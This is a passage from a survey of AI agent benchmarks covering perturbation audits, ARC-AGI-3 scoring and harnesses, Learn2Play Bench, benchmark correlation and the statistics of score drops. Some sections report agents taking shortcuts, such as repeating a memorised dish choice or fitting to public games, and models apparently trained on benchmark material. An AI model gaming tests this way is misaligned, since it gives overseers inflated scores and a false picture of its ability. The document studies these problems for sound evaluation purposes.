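| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| All changes | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

Retraining reversed about 89% of the drop in score from camera changes but only 11% of the drop from new starting poses, measured against the model's original 97.6%. The gain on starting poses could come from the extra training itself, because no comparison model had the same amount of further training on the old scenes.

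Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers made the data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in the altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded, so the robot saw old movements from new angles but no new movements. They left out moved targets because their automatic method couldn't reliably produce successful runs for them. The new camera angles differed from the test angles by only five degrees, so the jump to 92.8% doesn't show how well the robot would perform with a very different view.

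Retraining did little for the instructions that mattered most. In the Goal suite, success with reworded instructions rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%.

*LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, addresses the lack of new movements with 2,520 new human demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has several tasks, so the robot can't infer the task from the scene alone. The test adds changes in five levels, from small shifts in position to swapped objects, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. Models fine-tuned on the new demonstrations still did markedly worse as the levels rose. Each level keeps the earlier changes, so a low score at the last level doesn't show that the rewording caused it.

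### Newer models

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) reached 92.0% after training on the varied LIBERO-Plus data. Without that training, camera changes remained its main weakness.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned only on the official demonstrations scored 87.8% on the altered tasks and 98.2% on the original ones. It scored 96.2% with new starting poses, while none of the ten models in the 2025 audit had exceeded 50.3%. A different way of training on the same demonstrations removed most of the failures with new starting poses, so LIBERO's narrow demonstrations don't explain the earlier failures by themselves. The model still struggled with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects.

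Other recent results show that the same difficulty remains. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small model whose advantage over its rivals came mostly on tests that changed a scene's appearance. The model had trouble with moved objects, which its designers attribute to a limited ability to adapt its movements. They expect larger and more varied robot datasets to help.

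## Unseen games and other benchmarks: does a high score carry over?

The audits described so far altered tests that many of the agents had trained for. Researchers can also give agents a test they have never seen, or check whether agents that do well on one benchmark do well on others. The best models of late 2026 do much better on these tests than the small fine-tuned agents did on reworded ones. But these tests also show how much a score can depend on the harness.

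### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt gives winning as the goal but doesn't define what counts as a win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the agent has to discover by watching how the grid changes.

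The designers tried to rule out shortcuts in advance. They used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols in the games. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had random agents play for up to a million moves and required that these agents beat no level after the first. Random play is a useful trivial baseline, although a weaker one than Chen and Chen's Patrol script.

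There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. The other half are for a competition in which the systems run offline.

A much higher score on the public games than on the hidden ones could be a sign of overfitting, unless the public games are easier. ARC Prize's March paper describes them as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That gap could mean overfitting if the policy is right, but could be nothing unusual if the paper is right.

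### Scoring by efficiency

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few moves an agent needs, not just how many levels it completes. For each completed level,

level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. An agent scores 1% if it needs 100 moves where people need 10. Beating the human figure earns a little extra credit, up to a cap. A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on.

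An agent that finishes all five levels of a game with twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean the agent solved 30% of the games.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

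### Harnesses built around known games

A perfect score on the public games requires no skill. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves.

The foundation also tested for a less obvious kind of overfitting. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concludes that a harness's performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

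These two results don't support that conclusion well. The foundation itself says that neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another. Average scores for seen and unseen games would be better evidence than two examples, but the paper doesn't give them.

The competition provides better evidence because entrants can't see the games that decide it. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in June 2026 with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code, an approach that ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agent tests guesses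 about the rules with short series of moves, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

A system designed for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on ARC-AGI-3 games its designers have never seen. The competition doesn't test whether the same system would be good at other tasks, such as customer service.

Scores on the public games alone are harder to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports 95.35% for GPT-5.6 with a custom harness. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. Games that scored below 80 were rerun at a higher setting, and the better result was kept. The harness's designers could study all 25 games while building it, so it may be fitted to those games even though the method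 sounds general.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games, in per cent.

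| Model | Tested | Standard harness | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The November scores with the standard harness come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't name the harness, but that score is too far above 79% to be from the standard one.

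The score in the last column rose to 100% after someone adapted the test setup, but the adaptation had nothing to do with the games. In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

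OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products.

ARC Prize at first responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since decided to report scores both with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across reasoning settings with the standard harness, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves reasoning and allows compaction.

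Both columns are informative. A model that can play well only if it remembers its own reasoning has a real limitation, though most users will never encounter it. The adapted score is more relevant to the question of shortcuts, because the adapter gives the agent a better memory but no hints about the games.

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A memorised routine would not easily explain this, since the agent had to discover what each game was about.

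Hidden games prevent agents from recalling particular solutions, much as newer software tasks do for coding agents. But the foundation warns that a developer could still generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them. It suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use static puzzles. In one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark, so the model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material before. Such practice might still teach a fairly general skill at working out unfamiliar games, but the score would then be weaker evidence of how well the model handles other kinds of unfamiliar tasks.

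ARC Prize itself doesn't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many real tasks lack.

### The same rules in new surroundings

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent learns a game the first time it plays. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve over repeated attempts and whether what they learn still helps when the surroundings change.

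One paper introduces 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. An agent plays each game several times and can use its experience from earlier attempts, but the model is not retrained.

In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues also made a control version of these games, in which the agent plays the same instance ten times. They fitted a straight line to each agent's scores over the ten attempts. The line's slope is the average number of points gained per attempt, on a scale where 100 is a reference score, usually the best possible.

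| Agent | Slope, same instance | Slope, changing instances | Share of slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
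| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |

Codex and Claude Code are harnesses from the models' own developers. The other seven agents used the same open-source harness, OpenCode.

Seven of the nine agents learned more slowly when the instances changed, and the average slope fell from 4.0 to 2.9. Claude Sonnet 5 slowed the most. Its fitted line rises by 44 points over ten attempts at the same instance, but by 20 when the instances change.

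In the game Poisoner, the agent chooses dishes for a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts. If the menu never changes, the agent can just remember which dish worked, but only knowledge of the king's tastes will help with a new menu. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of five attempts, even though the king had rejected some of the dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 compared accepted and rejected dishes, inferred a condition involving five features, and repeatedly scored 100 with new menus.

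An agent learned the shortcut of serving the first dish during the test, with no training on the game. But even an agent that understood the rules might improve faster when the same instance keeps coming back, because remembering the exact answer is a sensible strategy there. The difference in slopes therefore doesn't measure shortcuts alone. The differences between agents are more informative. Opus 5 kept 86% of its slope when the instances changed and Sonnet 5 kept 46%, although Sonnet 5 had learned faster in the control version.

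An agent's slope also depends on its first score, because an agent that starts high has little room to improve. This may be why, in the control version, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower slope in Codex than in OpenCode, even though it did better in Codex across the whole benchmark. Each result comes from three runs per game, so differences of around half a point deserve little weight.

### How people did

Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 college students play each game. They report that top players scored higher than any agent. The peak scores of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, while Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 81.8.

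This comparison favours the humans. For each game, the researchers looked at the scores and picked the best of more than 20 students, whereas the agent's figure averages the peaks of three runs. The average student's peak was 43.6, and only one agent in the study, GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, scored lower, at 34.0. However, some agents used code, which the students weren't allowed to do.

The students may have explored more than the agents. In games that stayed the same, the average similarity between the actions in consecutive attempts, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.54 for the top three students in each game and 0.66 for agents built on Opus 5. After a drop in score, these students set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. The difference in how often they set personal bests is only about 1.4 standard errors,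 and some of the agents kept no memory of earlier attempts.

### One model, different harnesses

Li and colleagues also changed the harness while keeping the model fixed. Opus 5's average peak score over the 20 games was 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex. That 17.3-point gain is about as large as the 17.5-point gap between the two models in OpenCode.

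Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in *UniACE* by moving seven existing benchmarks into one shared harness. They kept each benchmark's tasks and rules for success, and compared the results with the published ones. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
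| AgentBench, Database | Llama 2 70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| AgentBench, web browsing | Llama 2 70B | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |

In Database, the original harness required actions in a particular text format, while the shared harness accepts structured tool calls. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose largely because it produced fewer unreadable commands. This is consistent with the many format errors in the first AgentBench results.

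In Gu and colleagues' audit, AgentLM-70B, the fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B, scored 42% in Database with the original action names. Llama 2 70B scored 55.5% in the shared harness without that fine-tuning. The two studies may differ in other ways, but a good part of what the model learned from fine-tuning on the recordings could have been how to operate one particular harness.

However, the shared harness isn't a neutral measure of ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the much stronger GPT-4o by 27 points at retail customer service in this harness. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer answers delayed its tool calls or broke the format. If so, the harness lowered GPT-4o's score for a habit that has little to do with customer service. The original scores also came from earlier runs by other teams, so differences besides the harness may have contributed.

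These results make it harder to test whether an agent's skill carries over from one benchmark to another. If a developer fine-tunes an agent in environment A and its score in environment B falls, the agent may have lost a skill, or it may have become so used to A's format that B's harness can't parse its output. Either could explain why early fine-tuned agents that did well in ALFWorld did badly in other text games. Running both environments through one harness removes a difference in format, but it can create new mismatches, as it did for GPT-4o.

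### Do high scores go together?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others. There would be little reason to expect this if scores mostly reflected shortcuts specific to each environment.

ARC Prize lists scores for 19 models or model families, tested between July and November 2026, on both the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 means that the models come in the same order on both and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Seven models appear in both ARC Prize's list and Li and colleagues' OpenCode comparison. For these, the rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 scores and peak scores in Learn2Play Bench is about 0.61. Models that did well on one again tended to do well on the other, but seven models are too few to conclude much.

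The usual way to summarise such a pattern is to assume that each model has one general ability, which affects its score on every benchmark:

score of model i on benchmark j = aⱼ + bⱼ · gᵢ + sᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, aⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, and bⱼ is how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The last term, sᵢⱼ, is the remainder, which includes luck, how well the model suits the harness, and real specialised skill, as well as any shortcut.

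Principal component analysis, a common way of estimating g, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. With two benchmarks on the same scale and a correlation of r, that sum captures (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, or about 94% for the two ARC-AGI rankings. But even two unrelated benchmarks would give 50%, so the share is less impressive than it sounds when there are only a few benchmarks.

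The correlation has several possible causes. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training, which would raise a general ability. Developers also train on many kinds of tasks at once, so separate, narrow skills could improve together. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks share a designer and a style, and the list seems to mix scores from different harnesses. The scores therefore do share a common factor, but it needn't be a single ability inside the models.

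### How one inflated score can go unnoticed

A high correlation across a group of models only loosely limits how far any one model can depart from the pattern.

ARC Prize's own list contains an exception. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% and 91.3%, but on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. The harness may account for part of this gap, but OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games.

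Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. For an exception in the other direction, suppose hypothetically that its developer had tuned it so heavily to the ARC-AGI-3 games that it scored 70% on them, with no improvement anywhere else. That would inflate its score by 67 points, but the rank correlation across the 19 models would fall only from 0.89 to about 0.82. Someone who looked only at the correlation would still conclude that the two benchmarks agree well.

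If every developer tuned its models to the same benchmark, the benchmark's correlation with other tests would not reveal the inflated scores. Adding 20 points to every model's score, for example, leaves the correlation unchanged. Correlations can therefore support using a benchmark to rank models, but they can't show that its scores are free of inflation.

To find a single inflated score, a tester can predict it from the model's other scores and check whether the actual score is much higher. Small models fine-tuned on ALFWorld would stand out. For example, Zeng and colleagues' 7B agent beat GPT-4 on ALFWorld but did poorly on SciWorld. A higher score than predicted doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut, because the model may be especially good at that kind of task.

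## What a fall in score under perturbation can and cannot show

A surprisingly high score is a good reason to run a perturbation audit. If the score then falls, the meaning of the fall depends on what the auditors changed and what they compared it with.

| Audit | What changed | What stayed the same | Main control | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, ALFWorld | Wording of commands | Rooms, goals and rules | Agents with no training on ALFWorld | Reliance on the old wording or format |
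| Gu and colleagues, AgentBench and AgentGym | Names of actions | Tasks, rules and scoring | The same models before fine-tuning | Reliance on the old names |
| Chen and Chen, ALFWorld | Room descriptions, the action list or both | Rooms and goals | Scripts that use only one input | Reliance on the altered input |
| Engländer and colleagues, planted solutions | An extra file or command with the answer | Tasks and grader | A prompt to run the file; a different file name | Little (the warning sign is an unused solution) |
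| Liu and colleagues, new instructions | The instruction | Earlier steps and current observation | The same models before fine-tuning | Little (the warning sign is a repeat of the old action) |
| Chen and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Issue text, names and code | The bug and the tests | 110 newer tasks | Memory, familiarity or the loss of helpful names |
| LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, robot arms | Objects, cameras, poses or instructions | The robot and usually the goal | Changes after which the old movement still works | A missing skill or reliance on a familiar scene |
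| Li and colleagues, Learn2Play Bench | Characters, objects or layout | Hidden rules | The same game without changes | Partly, memory of answers instead of rules |

A score might fall for at least five reasons other than a shortcut. The perturbation may have made the task harder, removed useful information, or made the input look strange. The grader may also mishandle the new form, or the agent may have been unlucky.

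### A harder task or missing information

The usual way to check whether a change made the task harder is to test agents that never trained on the original version, as in the calculation of how much of the fine-tuning gain survived. This check can fail when the change removes a clue that only a stronger agent could use. For example, removing the name "QuerySet" from a Django bug won't lower the score of an agent that couldn't repair the bug even with the name.

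For famous software projects, there may be no model to test that wasn't trained on the code, because most recent models were. Newer tasks can serve as the control instead, but it would take more than the 110 that Chen and colleagues used. It would also help to have people solve the disguised tasks. Chen and colleagues' reviewers confirmed that these tasks gave equivalent information to the originals, but they did so by inspecting them, which is much easier than solving them.

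Another control is to tell the agent what has changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with command-line tasks that an agent had solved. They used a language model to find an assumption behind each solution, such as a folder being writable, and then broke that assumption. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and an adapted one worked. On the task set with the highest original scores, the average score for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

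When the instructions stated the change but not how to handle it, the agents regained an average of 71.7% of the score they had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to work out what had changed, and the rest could reflect extra difficulty. An agent could also notice the change without revising its approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

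These falls aren't clear evidence of shortcuts, because an agent can reasonably assume that a working folder is writable. The researchers also selected changes that broke a known solution, so the average fall doesn't measure how often ordinary software updates make agents fail.

An auditor can rule out missing information as the cause of a fall in score by showing that the remaining information is enough to win. A version of Patrol won every new-room game in ALFWorld using only the action list, so an agent given blank room descriptions could still win.

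### Strange inputs and faulty graders

An agent may do worse simply because the input looks unlike anything it has seen. Tajdini and colleagues tested two models with neutral names for tools and their arguments before training them. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. These losses are small, and some of them may come from removing the information in the original names.

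One control is to make an equally odd change that shouldn't matter, as Chen and Chen did when they added irrelevant objects to room descriptions. They also propose letting a control agent practice on altered games, but an agent that improved might only have learned a new routine that fits those alterations.

Reversible changes, such as Gu and colleagues' renaming, guard against grading errors because the environment still receives the original commands. Chen and colleagues compare the project's final files, which still have their real names, with the original files and submit the difference to the usual tests, instead of grading the patch text that the agent writes. Auditors can also run a known correct solution through the altered version, as Singh and colleagues did.

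*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which rephrased requests and modified sets of tools lowered performance by 13 to 19%. Many of the errors were mismatched parameter values. A mismatch can be a real mistake or an equivalent value that the grader doesn't recognise, so someone should still read the rejected answers.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

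If an agent's true success rate is p and the benchmark has N tasks, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance error, is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

The table gives the result in percentage points for a success rate of 50%. The last column applies when the two scores come from independent sets of tasks.

| Tasks | One score | Difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
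| 134 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

In Gu and colleagues' AgentBench version of ALFWorld, which seems to have had 20 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 45% to 25% under the synonym perturbation. That 20-point drop is a difference of only four tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors.

Audits nearly always use the same tasks before and after the change, which allows a sharper comparison. Let L be the number of tasks the agent solved only before the change and G the number it solved only after. Then

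score gap = (L − G) / N

standard error = √( L + G − (L − G)² / N ) / N

Suppose an agent solves 250 of 500 tasks before the perturbation and 225 after, a fall of 5 percentage points. If it now fails 40 tasks it solved before and solves 15 it failed before, the standard error of the fall is 1.5 points, and the fall is very unlikely to be chance. If those numbers are 130 and 105, the standard error is 3.1 points, almost as large as if the two scores came from independent sets of tasks, and chance is a reasonable explanation.

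The first case is probably closer to what usually happens, because most tasks are either too hard or easy for a given agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so results varied on only 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the variance that the simple formula predicts. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks, which cancel out in a paired comparison.

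For small samples, an exact test is safer. If the change had no effect, each task whose result differed would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) used such a test, McNemar's test, on the 134 new-room games of ALFWorld. With a lookahead step added, a system called Jev won 41 games it had lost without the step and lost 4 it had won. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 100 million tries.

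The same test could show how strong the evidence is that the decoy list hurt GiGPO-7B, which won 11 fewer games with it. If the agent lost 11 games it had won without the list and gained none, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.1%. If it lost 16 and gained 5, the probability is 2.7%. Chen and Chen's overall scores are consistent with both cases, so publishing the result for each game would make the audit more informative with almost no extra work.

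### Repeated runs and biased selections

Running the same agent again also changes its score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even with settings that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations imply that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

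Repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few tasks. A hundred runs on 20 household tasks would measure an agent's ability on those 20 precisely, but its ability on another 20 could be quite different.

Comparing many agents or environments requires a stricter standard, because some large gaps will appear by luck. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) calculates the smallest difference that a paired test would detect four times out of five:

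detectable difference = z · s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired results. The multiplier z is 2.80 for a single comparison and 4.26 under the strictest correction for 78 comparisons. In the example with 40 losses and 15 gains, that correction raises the detectable difference from about 4 points to about 6.

A score can fall just because of which tasks are rerun. *Reveree* (2026) tested agents that work out how compiled programs behave. For each model, it altered and reran only the challenges that the model had already solved. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 challenges. It will solve about 50 the first time, but only about 25 of those the second time, even if nobody changes them. Rerunning the unaltered challenges as well would measure this effect. In one of *Reveree*'s two collections, no model's solve rate changed by more than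 5 points, so this bias can't have been large there.

### Why a small gap is weak evidence of skill

A fixed routine can keep its score when a perturbation changes something the routine doesn't depend on. Patrol still won every game with the decoy list when it read the room descriptions, and a robot can repeat the same movement after someone repaints the cup. An agent's score may also fall only slightly because it was already low.

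A worse agent can even have a smaller gap. On τ²-bench, Tajdini and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5-4B had the smallest gap of the models they compared, but Qwen3.5-4B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the original test and under every group of changes.

The gap between scores on original and changed tasks can grow even when an agent improves on both. Singh and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B ordinary training on command-line tasks, which raised its score from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. The gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the score on changed tasks remained about a fifth of the score on the originals. An audit should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

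An agent may also have a small gap because its developers trained it on the same changes the auditors use. This matters less the better that training carries over to other changes.

### Training on varied interfaces

In 2025, Lin and colleagues trained models with random strings in place of tool names, a method called function masking. Tajdini and colleagues point out that this removes one cue but leaves others, such as a tool's position in the list. Later studies varied more features and tested what transferred.

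Lv and colleagues trained agents on each of three kinds of altered data separately. The first three result columns show how many points of accuracy the agent lost under a change, so lower is better. The last column shows how often it correctly refused after an error made the task impossible.

| Training data | Forbidden tool | Message to switch tools | Reversed order of tools | Correct refusals (%) |
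|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| With unexpected messages | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| With impossible tasks | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| With altered names and descriptions | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6 |

Each kind of training mostly fixed the failure it resembled. Training with altered names also helped agents cope when the order of tools was reversed, but only training on impossible tasks taught them to refuse.

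Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests with typos, distracting extra tools and misleading information about cost or speed, but deliberately left out errors that occur while a tool is running. Such errors lowered the model's accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for an agent trained on clean examples. Training on the other changes therefore reduced the drop by about 27%.

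This may reflect a simple habit of retrying, because the new agent gave up less often after an error and the test gave full credit for calling the correct tool a second time. Training on a change didn't always help either. The agent had trained with extra tools, but adding them still lowered its score by about 15 points.

In a more direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained without the misleading information and then tested with it. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It rose to 30.3% with a training set of the same size that included misleading information, so a little over a third of that gain came without practice on misleading information.

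Tajdini and colleagues trained models with shuffled tools and inferior copies of each tool, then tested them on 13 other interface changes. All the scores here come from tests with neutral names. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on the varied interfaces raised accuracy by 19.1 points on the change used in training and by an average of 4.7 points on the others. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gains were 7.7 and 6.3 points, but nearly all of the 6.3-point gain came from one group of tests. Penalising inconsistent choices across interfaces added one to two points on the changes left out of training.

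The 13 test changes partly overlapped with training. Some of the inferior copies in training were described as slower, and choosing one counted as a mistake. Several tests also required the agent to choose a faster tool.

Too little variation in training can replace one shortcut with another. When Tajdini and colleagues added just one similar tool during training, the agent learned to rely on the tools' position. It chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first, but only 16.5% of the time when the more expensive tool came first.

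Varying the environment during training also helps. Singh and colleagues replaced half of Qwen3-8B's 8,000 training tasks with changed versions. The model then scored 27.6% on unseen changed tasks, compared with 11.1% after ordinary training, while its score on the original tasks stayed about the same. But the same language-model pipeline produced the changes for both training and testing, so the result mainly shows transfer to new tasks. On a second benchmark, TB-Lite, the score on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

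Robustness therefore extends beyond the changes used in training, but usually only partly. LIBERO-Plus found the same limit in robot arms, where retraining helped a lot with new camera angles but little with new starting poses. An audit of an agent trained this way should include a kind of change that the agent's developers didn't use.

### When an environment-specific score is enough

Suppose a company runs an agent in its own web shop and never renames the buttons. An agent that has memorised "click" will work there, and the company can use its score in that shop to judge how well.

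A developer can keep the agent's interface fixed with an adapter, a layer of software that translates all tool names into neutral ones and translates the agent's calls back. Tajdini and colleagues' trained WebShop agent scored 81.0 with an adapter. Misleading names can't confuse the agent because it never sees them.

That system needs the adapter. In a test where the agent had to choose a cheaper or faster tool, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.5% with neutral names and 28.7% with the original ones.

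However, an adapter for names can't stop a tool from failing or changing its behaviour. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that real use often lacks the clean inputs and fixed rules of experiments. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 changes to a documented problem, such as software freezing because two servers offered tools with the same name. The defence of narrow scores is therefore convincing when the agent's operator controls the whole interface, but much weaker when outside suppliers can change it.

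Under those fixed conditions, a score can help predict whether this agent, in this harness, will complete about the same share of similar new tasks. It can also support choosing one agent over another for that job, if the difference in their scores is larger than chance would explain. Both uses require a sound grader and test tasks the agent hasn't seen. A coding agent that remembers published fixes may score well on old bugs and do worse on new ones, even if the interface never changes.

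According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a broader claim requires that success depend on the ability in question. An ordinary ALFWorld score can't show that an agent observes rooms closely, because Patrol succeeds without doing so. Showing that would take a test that agents fail if they don't observe rooms closely.
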